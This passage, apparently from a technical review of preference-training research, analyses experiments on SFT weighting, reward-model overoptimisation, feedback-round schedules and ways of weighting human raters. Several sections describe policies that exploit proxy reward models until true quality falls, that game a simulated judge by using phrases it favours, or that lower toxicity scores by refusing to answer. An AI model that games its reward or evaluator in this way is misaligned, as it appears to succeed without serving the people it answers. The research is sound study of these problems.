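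Their explanation concerns the mismatch between the model that wrote the examples and the model that learns from them. A stronger model may begin a solution in a way that it can complete but the smaller model can't. SFT teaches the smaller model to begin in the same way, and it then gets stuck when it has to continue alone. Their method, PEAR, gives less weight to a token when the rest of the example is unlikely under the model in training:

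$$G_t = \gamma^{T-t} \prod_{j=t+1}^{T} \frac{\pi(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{data}}$ is the model that wrote the example, $T$ is the example's length and $\gamma$ is 0.999. The SFT loss on token $t$ is multiplied by the weight $G_t$. The researchers limit each later token's ratio to between about 0.92 and 1.35, so the weight becomes very small only when the two models' predictions differ over many tokens.

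PEAR raised the average single-attempt score after reinforcement learning on five mathematics benchmarks from 39% to 43% for Qwen3-4B and from 35% to 41% for Qwen3-8B. The gain was much larger for a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek, from 14% to 39%, but ordinary SFT had left that model with an unusually weak baseline. The same model had the largest gain the researchers highlight, 30 points on the AIME 2025 competition problems with eight attempts, from a baseline of 5%.

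The researchers also trained models on one set of puzzles and then ran reinforcement learning on another. Qwen3-8B solved 15.0% of the new puzzles without SFT, 53.3% with ordinary SFT and 61.7% with PEAR. Skipping SFT greatly lowered accuracy here, whereas in the mathematics experiments by Kang and colleagues it sometimes helped a Qwen3 model. One explanation is that Qwen3 could already solve enough mathematics problems for reinforcement learning to build on, but too few puzzles.

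PEAR requires the probability that the model that generated the data assigned to each token. When that model was unavailable, a substitute worked nearly as well, but Zhang and colleagues tested this only on text written by another language model. Examples written by contractors have no such probabilities, and a substitute model might represent human writers poorly.

Both studies used rewards that a program can check, so applying their findings to human preferences is an inference. Zhang and colleagues came closest to that setting with a test of instruction following, in which PEAR raised a small model's score on the IF-Eval benchmark from 37% to 58%. They left learned reward models to future work, and Kang and colleagues did not test DPO. The benefit of variety in the SFT model's answers is the finding most likely to carry over, because labellers have little to compare when answers are nearly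 identical.

Pass@k is harder to transfer to preference feedback. A developer could sample 64 answers and record the highest reward-model score, but that maximum would favour answers the reward model overrates. A checkable reward gives no credit for a wrong answer, while a reward model scores every answer, so training can improve the model even when all its sampled answers are poor. A narrow SFT model might therefore be less of a handicap with human preferences than in mathematics, but neither study can show this.

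## Simulated-labeller experiments on the timing of feedback rounds

Comparing offline, periodic and online feedback requires separate labels for each schedule, because each schedule produces different policies and so different responses to judge. Evaluating the resulting policies takes many more labels, since the differences between them are often small. Few researchers can pay people for this many labels, so most use a simulated labeller and treat its score, usually called the gold reward, as the true quality of a response.

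The simulated labeller is normally much larger than the reward models that learn from its labels. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture, so the simulated labeller should also have preferences that the smaller reward model can't fully reproduce.

### How overoptimisation depends on distance and data

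Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used this method in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* to make the first careful measurements of overoptimisation. Their simulated labeller, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, with the higher-scoring response in each pair always marked as preferred. They trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each one while tracking the gold reward.

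They optimised in two ways, with PPO and with best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Either way, the gold reward rose at first and later fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the curves are

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

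Here α and β are constants fitted to each reward model and method, and this β is unrelated to the KL coefficient. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. At 2.7 times that distance, or 7.4 times the KL divergence, the policy has lost all its gains. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their curves peaked later and higher. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then successfully predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

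Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, however large the models were. Beyond that, more comparisons gave higher gold rewards. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons made no difference. They also found that adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early, but warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

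DPO has the same problem, even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's win rates standing in for the gold reward. (A quadratic in $d$ fits about equally well, so the exact shape is uncertain.)

The 2022 experiments produced no neat formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat the true quality of each response as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, no policy can gain more than

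$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning is that $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the best of $n$ normal draws is only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above the average. If $p$ is 1, the limit is 3.9σ for 1,000 comparisons and 4.9σ for 100,000, so a hundred times as many labels allow only about a quarter more improvement. Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted growth with a 70-billion-parameter simulated labeller and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

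Their theorem assumes that the developer chooses all the pairs without knowing anything about the rewards, as in offline feedback. With periodic feedback, earlier labels affect the policy that generates later pairs, so the theorem doesn't show whether the same limit applies.

Gao and colleagues did make a prediction about new rounds. Suppose a developer covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model each time. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold reward is

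$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k).$$

A second round then adds $0.69\beta d$, a third $0.41\beta d$ and a fourth $0.29\beta d$. The returns diminish because the total distance is fixed. If every round instead ran to its own peak, four rounds would be worth exactly four times as much as one under the same assumptions. The researchers expected the formula to break down when the rounds become too short, but they did not test this.

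### Four rounds with different data, reward models and starting points

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter simulated labeller. Each round had four steps:

1. The latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions.
2. The simulated labeller chose between them.
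3. A new reward model, with 70 million parameters in the main runs, trained on the labels.
4. PPO optimised the policy for 6,000 steps.

The KL coefficient was only 0.0001, so the penalty did almost nothing to keep the policies from overoptimising. The researchers repeated most configurations with eight random seeds and measured the gold reward on 2,000 held-out instructions.

The experiments varied which rounds' data to keep, how to combine the reward models and where to restart the policy. The table gives the results with the smaller reward model.

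| Choice | Option | Gold reward by the fourth round |
|---|---|---|
| Data | All rounds pooled | Highest, with the clearest lead at KL divergences of 50 to 200 |
| Data | Equal samples from all rounds, 1,000 pairs in total | Slightly higher than with the latest round only |
| Data | Latest round only | Much higher than in round one, but lower than with pooled data |
| Reward model | Latest only | About as high as any combination |
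| Reward model | Average of all models' scores | No significant gain over the latest model |
| Reward model | One model with averaged parameters | Similar to averaging the scores |
| Starting point | SFT model | Highest and most reliable |
| Starting point | Part of the way from the last start to the last policy | Rose steadily but stayed below restarts from SFT |
| Starting point | Last policy | Never recovered from early overoptimisation |

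The equal-samples option helps explain why pooling worked. By the fourth round, the pooled dataset had 4,000 pairs, while the equal-samples dataset had the same mix of rounds but only 1,000 pairs. Pooling did clearly better, so the number of pairs mattered. Mixing data from different rounds mattered less, since equal samples only slightly outperformed 1,000 pairs from the latest round. Allowing the sampled data to repeat a prompt also made little difference.

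New responses helped even when the number of comparisons stayed the same. The round-one reward model and the latest-only reward model in round four each trained on 1,000 pairs, but the round-four pairs came from a policy that had already been through three rounds. Beyond a KL divergence of about 200, optimising against the round-one model drove the gold reward below zero, while optimising against the round-four model kept it positive. This agrees with the theoretical argument that a reward model needs comparisons on the responses the policy currently produces.

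Wolf and colleagues did not test a reward model trained on 4,000 pairs from the SFT model, so it is unclear how much better four rounds are than one large round with the same number of labels. The small rounds may also exaggerate the benefit of pooling, because each had only 1,000 pairs, and the reward models in the 2022 experiments learned little from fewer than about 2,000.

For most methods, gains shrank after three rounds, and every method still showed some overoptimisation after four. In later rounds, the average scores of the reward model and the simulated labeller moved closer together, but their score distributions still diverged once the policy had moved far enough from the SFT model.

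Restarting each round from SFT was reliable because it discarded any bad behaviour the policy had learned. But it also discarded the useful part of the previous optimisation, so only the data and reward models carried over. Continuing from the last policy keeps that progress, but in these experiments the policy overoptimised again in round two, and its average gold reward did not rise above zero in rounds three and four. Its responses had also become less varied, which gave PPO a narrower range to learn from.

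Wolf and colleagues' experiment shows that later rounds may not repair a badly overoptimised policy, but it isn't strong evidence against the 2022 formula. The formula does describe the scheme that failed, in which each round continues from the last policy. However, it favours many short rounds, and these rounds were long enough to run well past the peak. Wolf and colleagues themselves recommend stopping early if the policy doesn't restart from SFT.

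With larger reward models (160 million parameters each), averaging their scores or using the lowest score nearly matched pooled data by the fourth round. The intermediate starting point also improved substantially. Restarting from SFT with pooled data was still the most reliable method, but the ranking of the others could change again with models of the size that developers deploy.

### The same instructions in one round or three

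Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Implicit Preferences from User-Generated Content*, compared two training schedules using the same 60,000 instructions, which they derived from text that people had posted online. A 7-billion-parameter judge model scored Mistral-7B-Instruct's responses, using the original text as a reference answer. In one version, they trained the model with DPO on all the instructions at once. In the other, they split the instructions into three sets of 20,000 and sampled new responses from the updated model before each round.

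| Training | Length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 | Gain from the round | Change in answer length from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.11% | | |
| One round of 60,000 | 35.93% | 18.82 points | +2% |
| First round of 20,000 | 30.85% | 13.74 points | +9% |
| Second round | 34.07% | 3.22 points | +31% |
| Third round | 37.51% | 3.44 points | +54% |

Three rounds beat one by 1.58 points in length-controlled win rate. With 805 test questions, a win rate near 37% has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so chance could explain the difference. The raw win rate favoured three rounds by much more, 42.31% to 33.05%, but the answers had also grown by half. The length-controlled result is therefore the better guide, and it suggests that splitting the data had only a small benefit.

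The first round of feedback brought most of the improvement, which is weak evidence of diminishing returns because any training on a reasonable set of preferences may bring a large initial gain. The third round added slightly more than the second.

### Google DeepMind's comparison of four schedules

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger benefits. The Google DeepMind team started with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model after SFT and collected labels on 200,000 different prompts in batches of 64. Their simulated labeller was a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human preferences. They converted its scores into Bradley-Terry probabilities and sampled each choice from them, so the labels were sometimes inconsistent, as a person's would be.

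They compared four ways of collecting and using the labels:

- *Offline.* The SFT model wrote all the pairs. The developers then trained a reward model on the labels and optimised the policy against it.
- *Periodic.* After every 400 batches, or 25,600 labels, they trained a new reward model on all the labels so far and a new policy from the SFT model. That policy wrote the next set of pairs.
- *Online.* They updated the reward model and the policy after every batch of 64 labels.
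- *Uncertainty-guided.* They added 100 small networks to the online reward model to estimate how uncertain it was. The policy wrote sixteen responses to each prompt, and the labeller judged the pair on which the networks' predictions varied most.

One of the team's prompts illustrates which pairs of answers the uncertainty-guided method selects. The task was to classify the sentiment of a passage about drinking water as positive or negative. The least useful pair of answers was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", since a choice between them gives almost no information about which content is right. The most useful pair was "positive" and "Neutral".

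All three alternatives did much better than offline training. The uncertainty-guided version needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the offline version's performance with 200,000. The periodic version pooled data and restarted from SFT, the combination that worked best in Wolf and colleagues' experiments. Asghari and colleagues report that periodic training helps more as the rounds get shorter, but training new models more often takes more computation.

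At 20,000 labels, the periodic version was still in its first round, so it was identical to offline training. The tenfold reduction in labels therefore comes from updating after every batch and choosing informative pairs, and it doesn't measure the benefit of a few large rounds.

### Why online training could collapse

Earlier online algorithms improved for a while and then got sharply worse, which the team calls "tanking". Going back to a policy from before the drop, or delaying the drop with a lower learning rate, gave worse results than the team's own solution.

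Their policy update compares two responses, $Y$ and $Y'$. It changes the log probability of $Y$ in proportion to

$$P(Y \succ Y') - \tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon,$$

where the reward model supplies the probability and ε is a small positive number that they call an affirmative nudge. The update uses each pair in both orders. Suppose the reward model gives one response a 70% chance of winning. Without the nudge, the update raises that response with a weight of 0.2 and lowers the other with the same weight. If ε were 0.05, the weights would be 0.25 and −0.15.

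A plausible reason this helps is that lowering a response's probability frees probability for all other text, including text the policy has never sampled and the reward model has never scored. The nudge favours responses the policy has produced. An outdated reward model is probably not the main cause of the collapse, because the online reward model kept learning from new responses.

### Interpreting the tenfold and thousandfold gains

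The paper's most striking figure is a projection that uncertainty-guided training on one million labels would match offline training on one billion, a 1,000-fold gain. No experiment used that many labels. The team fitted the formula

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

to the win rates after $n$ labels, with separate values of $a$ and $b$ for each method, and extended the curves. For the offline method, this means extending a curve to 5,000 times the largest number of labels tested. The projection is also sensitive to the fit. A tenfold gain at 20,000 labels and a thousandfold gain at one million together imply that $b$ is about 2.2 times as large for the uncertainty-guided method as for offline training. If it were only twice as large, the projected gain would be 500-fold.

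Measuring the benefit in labels saved can also make a moderate improvement look very large. If offline gains grow with the square root of $\log M$, as Aouad and colleagues found, then a method that gains 10% more reward from 200,000 labels does as well as offline training on about 2.6 million, a 13-fold saving. The saving is real, and it matters if human labels are the main cost, but it is a poor measure of how much better the answers are.

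The schedules also differed in more than timing. In each online update, the policy wrote sixteen responses per prompt and trained partly on the responses the reward model ranked best and worst, then repeated this on a second batch of prompts. The offline policy trained on one random pair per prompt. The paper describes the nudge only for the online methods, and the team tuned each method separately by trial and error. An online version without a reward model beat offline training by some margin but was far behind the full online method, so frequent updates explain only part of the gain. The fairest comparison is between the online and uncertainty-guided versions, which differ mainly in which pairs they send to the labeller.

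The simulated labeller also judged the results. If it favoured a certain phrase for no good reason, a policy could raise its win rate by using that phrase, and a more efficient method would learn to do so sooner. Gao and colleagues consider this the main limitation of their own experiments too, because a simulated labeller can be used to measure how far a reward model departs from the labels, but not how far the labels depart from what people want. The tenfold saving is good evidence that the method learns this labeller's preferences quickly. A trial in which one group of people supplies the labels and another judges the answers would show whether the saving carries over to human preferences.

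### New responses without new human labels

In some experiments called "online", only the responses are new, and a fixed model labels them. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known example. It compares online and offline training using IPO, a relative of DPO that pushes the margin between two responses towards a fixed target. The offline version trained on the responses in existing datasets. The online version trained on the policy's own responses, labelled by a preference model trained on the same datasets.

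On all four datasets, the online version reached a higher peak and generally did better at the same KL divergence. The researchers searched over settings for the offline version but hardly tuned the online one, which makes the result more convincing. Neither wider coverage nor higher-quality offline responses explained the gap, and larger policies did not remove it. The offline policies were better at ranking pairs of responses but worse at writing them, like the DPO models with a very small β described earlier. Since both versions relied on the same original labels, the experiment supports sampling from the current policy rather than asking people for more labels.

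In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) published an open recipe for repeated feedback rounds on the same principle. They trained a preference model on public datasets and used it to label new responses, because few open-source developers can afford continuous human feedback. The recipe made the method easier to reproduce, but any errors the preference model had learned from those datasets could affect its labels in every round.

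Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) later studied how often the model that writes the responses needs updating, in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and copied the latest parameters to the response-writing model after every $s$ training steps. A program checked answers to mathematics problems, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored answers to ordinary chat prompts. The researchers call the schedules between fully online and offline "semi-online". The chat columns show results judged by GPT-4o.

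| Steps between updates | Math500 accuracy | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4% | 32.0% | 27.8 |
| No updates (offline) | 53.7% | 39.4% | 38.2 |
| 100 | 58.9% | Unstable | Unstable |
| 10 | 57.2% | 61.1% | 43.0 |
| 5 | Not reported | 58.5% | 49.8 |
| 1 (online) | 58.7% | 62.8% | 50.4 |

On mathematics, updating every 100 steps worked as well as updating after every step. Lanchantin and colleagues conclude that semi-online and online training also perform similarly on chat. The AlpacaEval results support this, but on ArenaHard, updating every ten steps scored seven points lower than online training, well outside the margins of error.

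These intervals are very short for human labelling. The chat runs lasted 1,500 steps, so a ten-step schedule would require 150 rounds of labelling. A 100-step schedule would need only fifteen, which is much more practical, but it was too unstable to evaluate on chat with the team's settings. The results are therefore more useful for deciding how to organise computation than for deciding how often to consult people.

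In some runs the reference policy changed whenever the response-writing model did, so the schedules could differ in how often the reference changed as well as in how old the responses were. This mattered on mathematics, where online training with a fixed reference could make answers collapse to a very short length.

Other developers have adopted semi-online training mainly for its efficiency. *CoRe* (2026), a system that rewrites queries for video search, builds a set of preference pairs at the start of each training phase and reuses it until the next. The *CoRe* paper reports experience consistent with the claim that this closes most of the gap to online training. *Property-driven Protein Inverse Folding With Multi-Objective Preference Alignment* (2026) uses the same approach to design proteins and cites the 2025 experiments to justify it. Neither paper independently tests the schedule.

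### When older responses are still useful

An old response can be as useful as a fresh one. In the fourth round of the experiments by Wolf and colleagues, three quarters of the pooled pairs came from earlier policies, and leaving them out made the results worse. Old comparisons can train a reward model to recognise faults that the current policy rarely shows but might return to under optimisation.

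Methods such as DPO, which train the policy directly on the pairs, seem to depend more on where the responses come from. Tang and colleagues improved offline training by using responses similar to those of the SFT model the policy started from. This helps early in training, but the responses become less representative of the policy's outputs as the policy changes.

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* describes versions of DPO that converge faster when some responses come from the current policy and others from a uniform sampler. Mixing the two probably improves exploration, because the uniform sampler does not favour responses that the policy already prefers.

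*Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that part of online training's advantage may come from flaws in DPO, so a better offline loss could narrow the gap. Tang and colleagues' 2024 experiments give some reason to doubt this, because the gap persisted when they changed the type of loss, although they did not test this newer one. Offline training is considerably simpler to run, so a developer might reasonably prefer it even if the resulting model gave slightly worse answers.

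## Experiments that reweight real people's ratings

To study how disagreement between raters affects a model, researchers need ratings from many people rather than a single simulated labeller, and a record of who gave each rating. They also have to decide what counts as a better model, which is difficult because people who disagree about an answer will often disagree about that too.

### Models trained on different groups' ratings

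For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through an online research platform. Each person rated five chatbot responses on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which gave 27,375 ratings. Every prompt was about gender, and some were hostile (one asked why Australian women are "so aggressive and stupid"). The responses came from a 7-billion-parameter model without safety training, which the researchers sometimes told to answer as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person. About three people rated each response, and their ratings differed in 85% of cases.

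Some of the disagreement was associated with participants' gender, race and politics. Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating. The paper describes this as men finding the responses "18% less toxic", but the difference in probability is smaller. If half of women called a response toxic, about 45% of men would. Black participants had 44% higher odds than White participants of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness, and conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals.

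The researchers then used DPO to train seven open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on one group's ratings at a time. All seven were "uncensored" versions with little or no safety training. The two groups in each comparison supplied equal numbers of ratings. GPT-4o-mini rated the toxicity of the trained models' responses between 0 and 1 and marked whether each response showed emotional awareness.

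| Groups compared | Quality scored | Difference between the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal minus conservative | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White minus Black | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Female minus male | Toxicity | −0.035 |

All three differences were statistically significant, so the choice of raters does affect the model. The scores are weaker evidence that one model was more emotionally aware than another. Conservative and Black participants had rated the original responses as more emotionally aware than liberal and White participants had. If GPT-4o-mini's scoring is closer to that of liberal and White raters, a model that had correctly learned what the other groups value would receive lower scores. Two experts checked 50 of the scores and agreed with 85% of them, but this shows only that the scoring matched the experts' standard. The researchers could have asked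 people from each group to judge both models.

People in the same group also often disagreed about what was toxic. Agreement within each group was between 0.33 and 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A developer who gave conservatives' ratings more weight would therefore amplify many conflicting opinions, along with whatever conservatives have in common.

### Five ways to handle disagreement

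Ali and colleagues also compared five ways of turning the same toxicity ratings into training data. The table shows the change in toxicity, as scored by GPT-4o-mini, relative to the untrained models, pooled across all seven models. The label counts follow from the number of participants and responses.

| Method | Toxicity labels available | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
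| Average the ratings and round | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Majority vote, with ties broken at random | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| Keep one rater's rating at random | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Keep only responses with full consensus | About 260 | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is informative and that majority voting and consensus filtering suppress minority views. They emphasise that keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting and about six times as much as full consensus.

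However, keeping every rating left about 21 times as many labels as requiring consensus. The researchers acknowledge that consensus leaves fewer examples, but they did not rerun the comparison with equal amounts of data or report how many training pairs each method produced. Consensus may therefore have done poorly mostly because its dataset was very small. The same problem affects their finding that five-point ratings worked better than binary ones (−0.242 against −0.198), because they made the binary version by merging categories and discarding neutral ratings.

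Averaging, majority voting and random choice all started from the same 1,761 responses, and averaging did clearly better than the other two. Majority voting probably did poorly because it works badly with three raters and five categories. If three people rate a response 2, 4 and 5, no rating has a majority and the method picks one at random. Two raters who disagree always tie. Majority voting therefore often amounts to random choice, and the two methods had almost the same result. Preference training usually asks raters which of two answers is better, and a majority vote on that question would produce far fewer ties.

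Averaging also erases disagreement, since ratings of 1 and 5 become a 3, as if both raters had been neutral. Yet averaging did about as well as keeping every rating, with a third as many labels. This supports using everyone's ratings, but the benefit could come from cancelling out noise rather than from including minority views.

Noise was probably a serious problem because of how the researchers built their preference pairs. Participants rated single responses, and the researchers treated a higher-rated response as preferred to a lower-rated one. Each participant saw only five responses drawn at random, so the two ratings in a pair would usually have come from different people. A strict rater's 3 might express the same opinion as a lenient rater's 4. Averaging over several raters makes it less common to mistake such differences in strictness for preferences.

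Lower toxicity is also a doubtful measure of success. When the researchers trained models only on ratings of emotional awareness, toxicity still fell by 0.146, as much as when they used one randomly chosen toxicity rating per response. Almost any training towards kinder answers may lower the toxicity scores of uncensored models, because they have a lot of room to become politer. A model could also score well by refusing to answer. The participants had rated helpfulness, but the researchers did not measure how helpful the trained models were.

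If the aim is to represent people who disagree, a toxicity score can rank a more representative model lower. Suppose a third of raters consider a blunt answer harmless. A model that took their view into account would give blunt answers more often, and GPT-4o-mini would give it a worse score. A more informative test would hold back some ratings from each group and measure how well each model's preferences match them.

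### Panels drawn by lot

A developer could instead choose raters who resemble the population the model will serve. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) borrowed sortition from citizens' assemblies. Sortition means choosing members by lot, here with quotas so that the panel resembles the population. They applied it to PRISM, which records its raters' demographics, with US adults as the target population.

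They set quotas for ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. Each category's share of the panel could be up to about a tenth larger or smaller than its share of the population. The largest panel that could meet every quota, drawn from 1,394 PRISM raters, had 145 people. Many panels can meet such quotas, so the team used the LEXIMIN algorithm to set the odds of drawing each one. It makes the least likely person's chance of selection as high as possible, then does the same for the next least likely, and so on. Two people with the same characteristics have the same chance.

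The team used this lottery in two ways. The hard version draws one panel $S$ of $k = 145$ people and trains only on their preferences. The soft version keeps all the raters and weights each by $q_j$, their probability of selection. With $\mathcal{L}_j$ as the average loss on rater $j$'s pairs, the two objectives are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hard}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in S} \mathcal{L}_j, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j} q_j\,\mathcal{L}_j.$$

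The hard objective equals the soft one when averaged over all the panels the lottery might draw. The average selection probability is about 10%, so someone with a 50% chance would have five times the average weight. Both versions stop people from gaining influence by rating more responses.

The researchers trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They compared both versions with the pretrained model and with models trained with DPO on either all of PRISM or a subset that its creators had marked as representative of the US. To test the models, they used 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on in an earlier study. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the models' answers by how well they followed it. In the average scores below, 0 means a model always ranked last and 4 means it always ranked first.

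| Training of Llama-3.1-8B | Raters | Preference pairs | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard panel | 145 | 5,737 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's US subset | 230 | 9,541 | 2.12 |
| Soft panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2.01 |
| All of PRISM, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.93 |
| No preference training | – | – | 1.49 |

The order was the same at all three model sizes, and most of the gaps were wider in the larger models. In direct comparisons at 8 billion parameters, the hard-panel model beat the model trained on all of PRISM 61.8% of the time, and the soft-panel model beat it 52.0% of the time. The soft-panel model's small gain could have come from the demographic weights or from giving each rater a total weight that did not depend on how many pairs they supplied. The experiment can't separate these two effects because the unweighted model had neither correction.

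The large gap between the hard and soft panels is puzzling, since the two objectives are equal on average. If representativeness were the main cause of the improvement, the soft panel, which had ten times as many pairs to learn from, should have done about as well. Sana and colleagues suggest that the hard panel beat PRISM's own US subset because LEXIMIN protects people with rare characteristics and treats similar people alike, but the soft weights come from the same lottery and have both properties.

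Another possibility is that repeated training on a small dataset helped. Every model was trained for 3,538 steps, so the hard-panel model was trained on each of its pairs about 20 times and the US-subset model about 12 times, while the other two were trained on theirs twice. All of them started from pretrained models with no SFT, so the extra passes may have made the first two better at chat.

To check for one form of this problem, the researchers measured how far each model's parameters had moved from their starting values. The changes were larger for the hard panel and the US subset, so they retrained those two models with fewer steps to match the others. The ranking stayed the same, and the hard panel's lead over the US subset shrank only from 0.34 to 0.32. The size of the updates is therefore unlikely to explain the ranking, but the two models were still trained on each pair about 12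 and 7 times. A stronger control would be a model trained in the same way on ratings from 145 people drawn without quotas.

The hard-panel result also comes from a single draw of the lottery, and a different panel could have produced a different gap. The paper's confidence intervals reflect only variation between questions and between the judge's rankings. Only 56 of the 145 panel members were in the US part of PRISM, and 27 were in the UK part. The panel's demographics matched those of US adults, but a British Catholic and an American Catholic may want different things from a chatbot.

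### Weighting raters by reliability

Weighting raters by demographic group leaves careless raters in the data. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) gave more influence to raters whose judgements seemed more accurate. They used a version of the Dawid–Skene method that allows for ties. It estimates how often each rater would choose the first response, the second response or a tie when each of those labels is correct. A rater's reliability is their average accuracy over the three cases. The researchers dropped pairs for which the label inferred from these estimates was a tie.

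They then weight the remaining pairs by agreement. Let $P$ be the share of total reliability that belongs to annotators who chose the first response, leaving out those who called it a tie. The pair's DPO loss is multiplied by

$$\tilde{s} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\tanh\left(\frac{1 - H(P)}{\lambda}\right) + 1\right], \qquad H(P) = -P\log_2 P - (1-P)\log_2(1-P).$$

The entropy $H$ is 0 when the annotators all agree and 1 when they are evenly split. In the main experiments $\lambda$ is 1. The method gives disputed pairs less weight but still uses them. With four equally reliable annotators, the formula as printed gives a unanimous pair a weight of 0.88, a three-to-one pair 0.59 and an evenly split pair 0.50.

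The main test used MultiPref, a dataset with four judgements on each of 10,461 pairs, from a pool of 227 annotators. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO, SimPO and IPO. Adding the reliability method raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 0.9 to 7.0 points in all six combinations of model and training method. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, it improved results in four combinations and made them slightly worse in two.

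Tests of the separate parts suggest that the weights did little. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on MultiPref.

| Training data | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary combined labels | 35.55% | 43.7% |
| Ordinary labels, leaving out judgements that annotators were unsure of | 36.08% | 45.2% |
| Agreement weights only | 35.77% | 42.5% |
| Reliability-based labels only | 37.48% | 45.4% |
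| Reliability-based labels and agreement weights | 38.30% | 46.6% |

On their own, the agreement weights made almost no difference on one benchmark and slightly lowered the score on the other. Most of the gain came from the reliability-based labels. Under these labels, 29% of pairs were ties, compared with 12% under the ordinary method, so the final model trained on about 7,400 pairs instead of 9,200. Dropping disputed pairs may account for much of the improvement. Huang and colleagues tried to rule this out by removing judgements that annotators had marked as unsure, but these made up only 4% of the total. They did not test whether dropping the most evenly split pairs, without estimating annotators' reliability, would have worked as well.

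Stronger weighting did not help either. With $\lambda = 3$, the weights for unanimous and evenly split pairs are 0.66 and 0.50, so they are closer to equal than in the main experiments. This setting gave the best AlpacaEval result, 39.08%, although it did slightly worse on Arena-Hard. Using $1 - H$ directly, which gives an evenly split pair no weight at all, scored 35.54% on AlpacaEval, no better than ordinary DPO. (Smaller weights also make every update smaller, so slower learning could be part of the reason.)

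A second dataset, HelpSteer2, had no annotator identifiers, so the researchers treated everyone who gave the first judgement on a pair as one annotator, everyone who gave the second as another, and so on. The method still improved the length-controlled scores, most of all with SimPO, but a reliability score shared by everyone who judged third is weak evidence of any one person's reliability. The baselines were also weak. Llama did worse after training on this dataset with ordinary DPO than before, and with the reliability method it did about the same as before training.

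Pairs that annotators disagree about lose influence. In the researchers' examples, all four annotators agreed on which response better explained a Sierpinski triangle, a geometric figure, but they disagreed about two lists of ways to keep food warm. More generally, questions with a checkable answer received high weights, while creative writing and personal advice received low ones, so a model trained this way should learn most from questions that depend little on taste.

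### When a rating may not reflect a preference

Ali and colleagues treat disagreement as information about people's values, while Huang and colleagues treat much of it as error. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that both approaches skip the earlier question of whether the rater had a preference at all. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions they have no opinion on, and may answer differently a few months later. People also form opinions on the spot, so their answers depend on what the wording brings to mind.

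The researchers looked for cases in PRISM where the same person had rated the same or nearly the same exchange more than once. In 136 of 683 such cases, or 20%, the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with a standard greeting on three occasions and rated it 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model.

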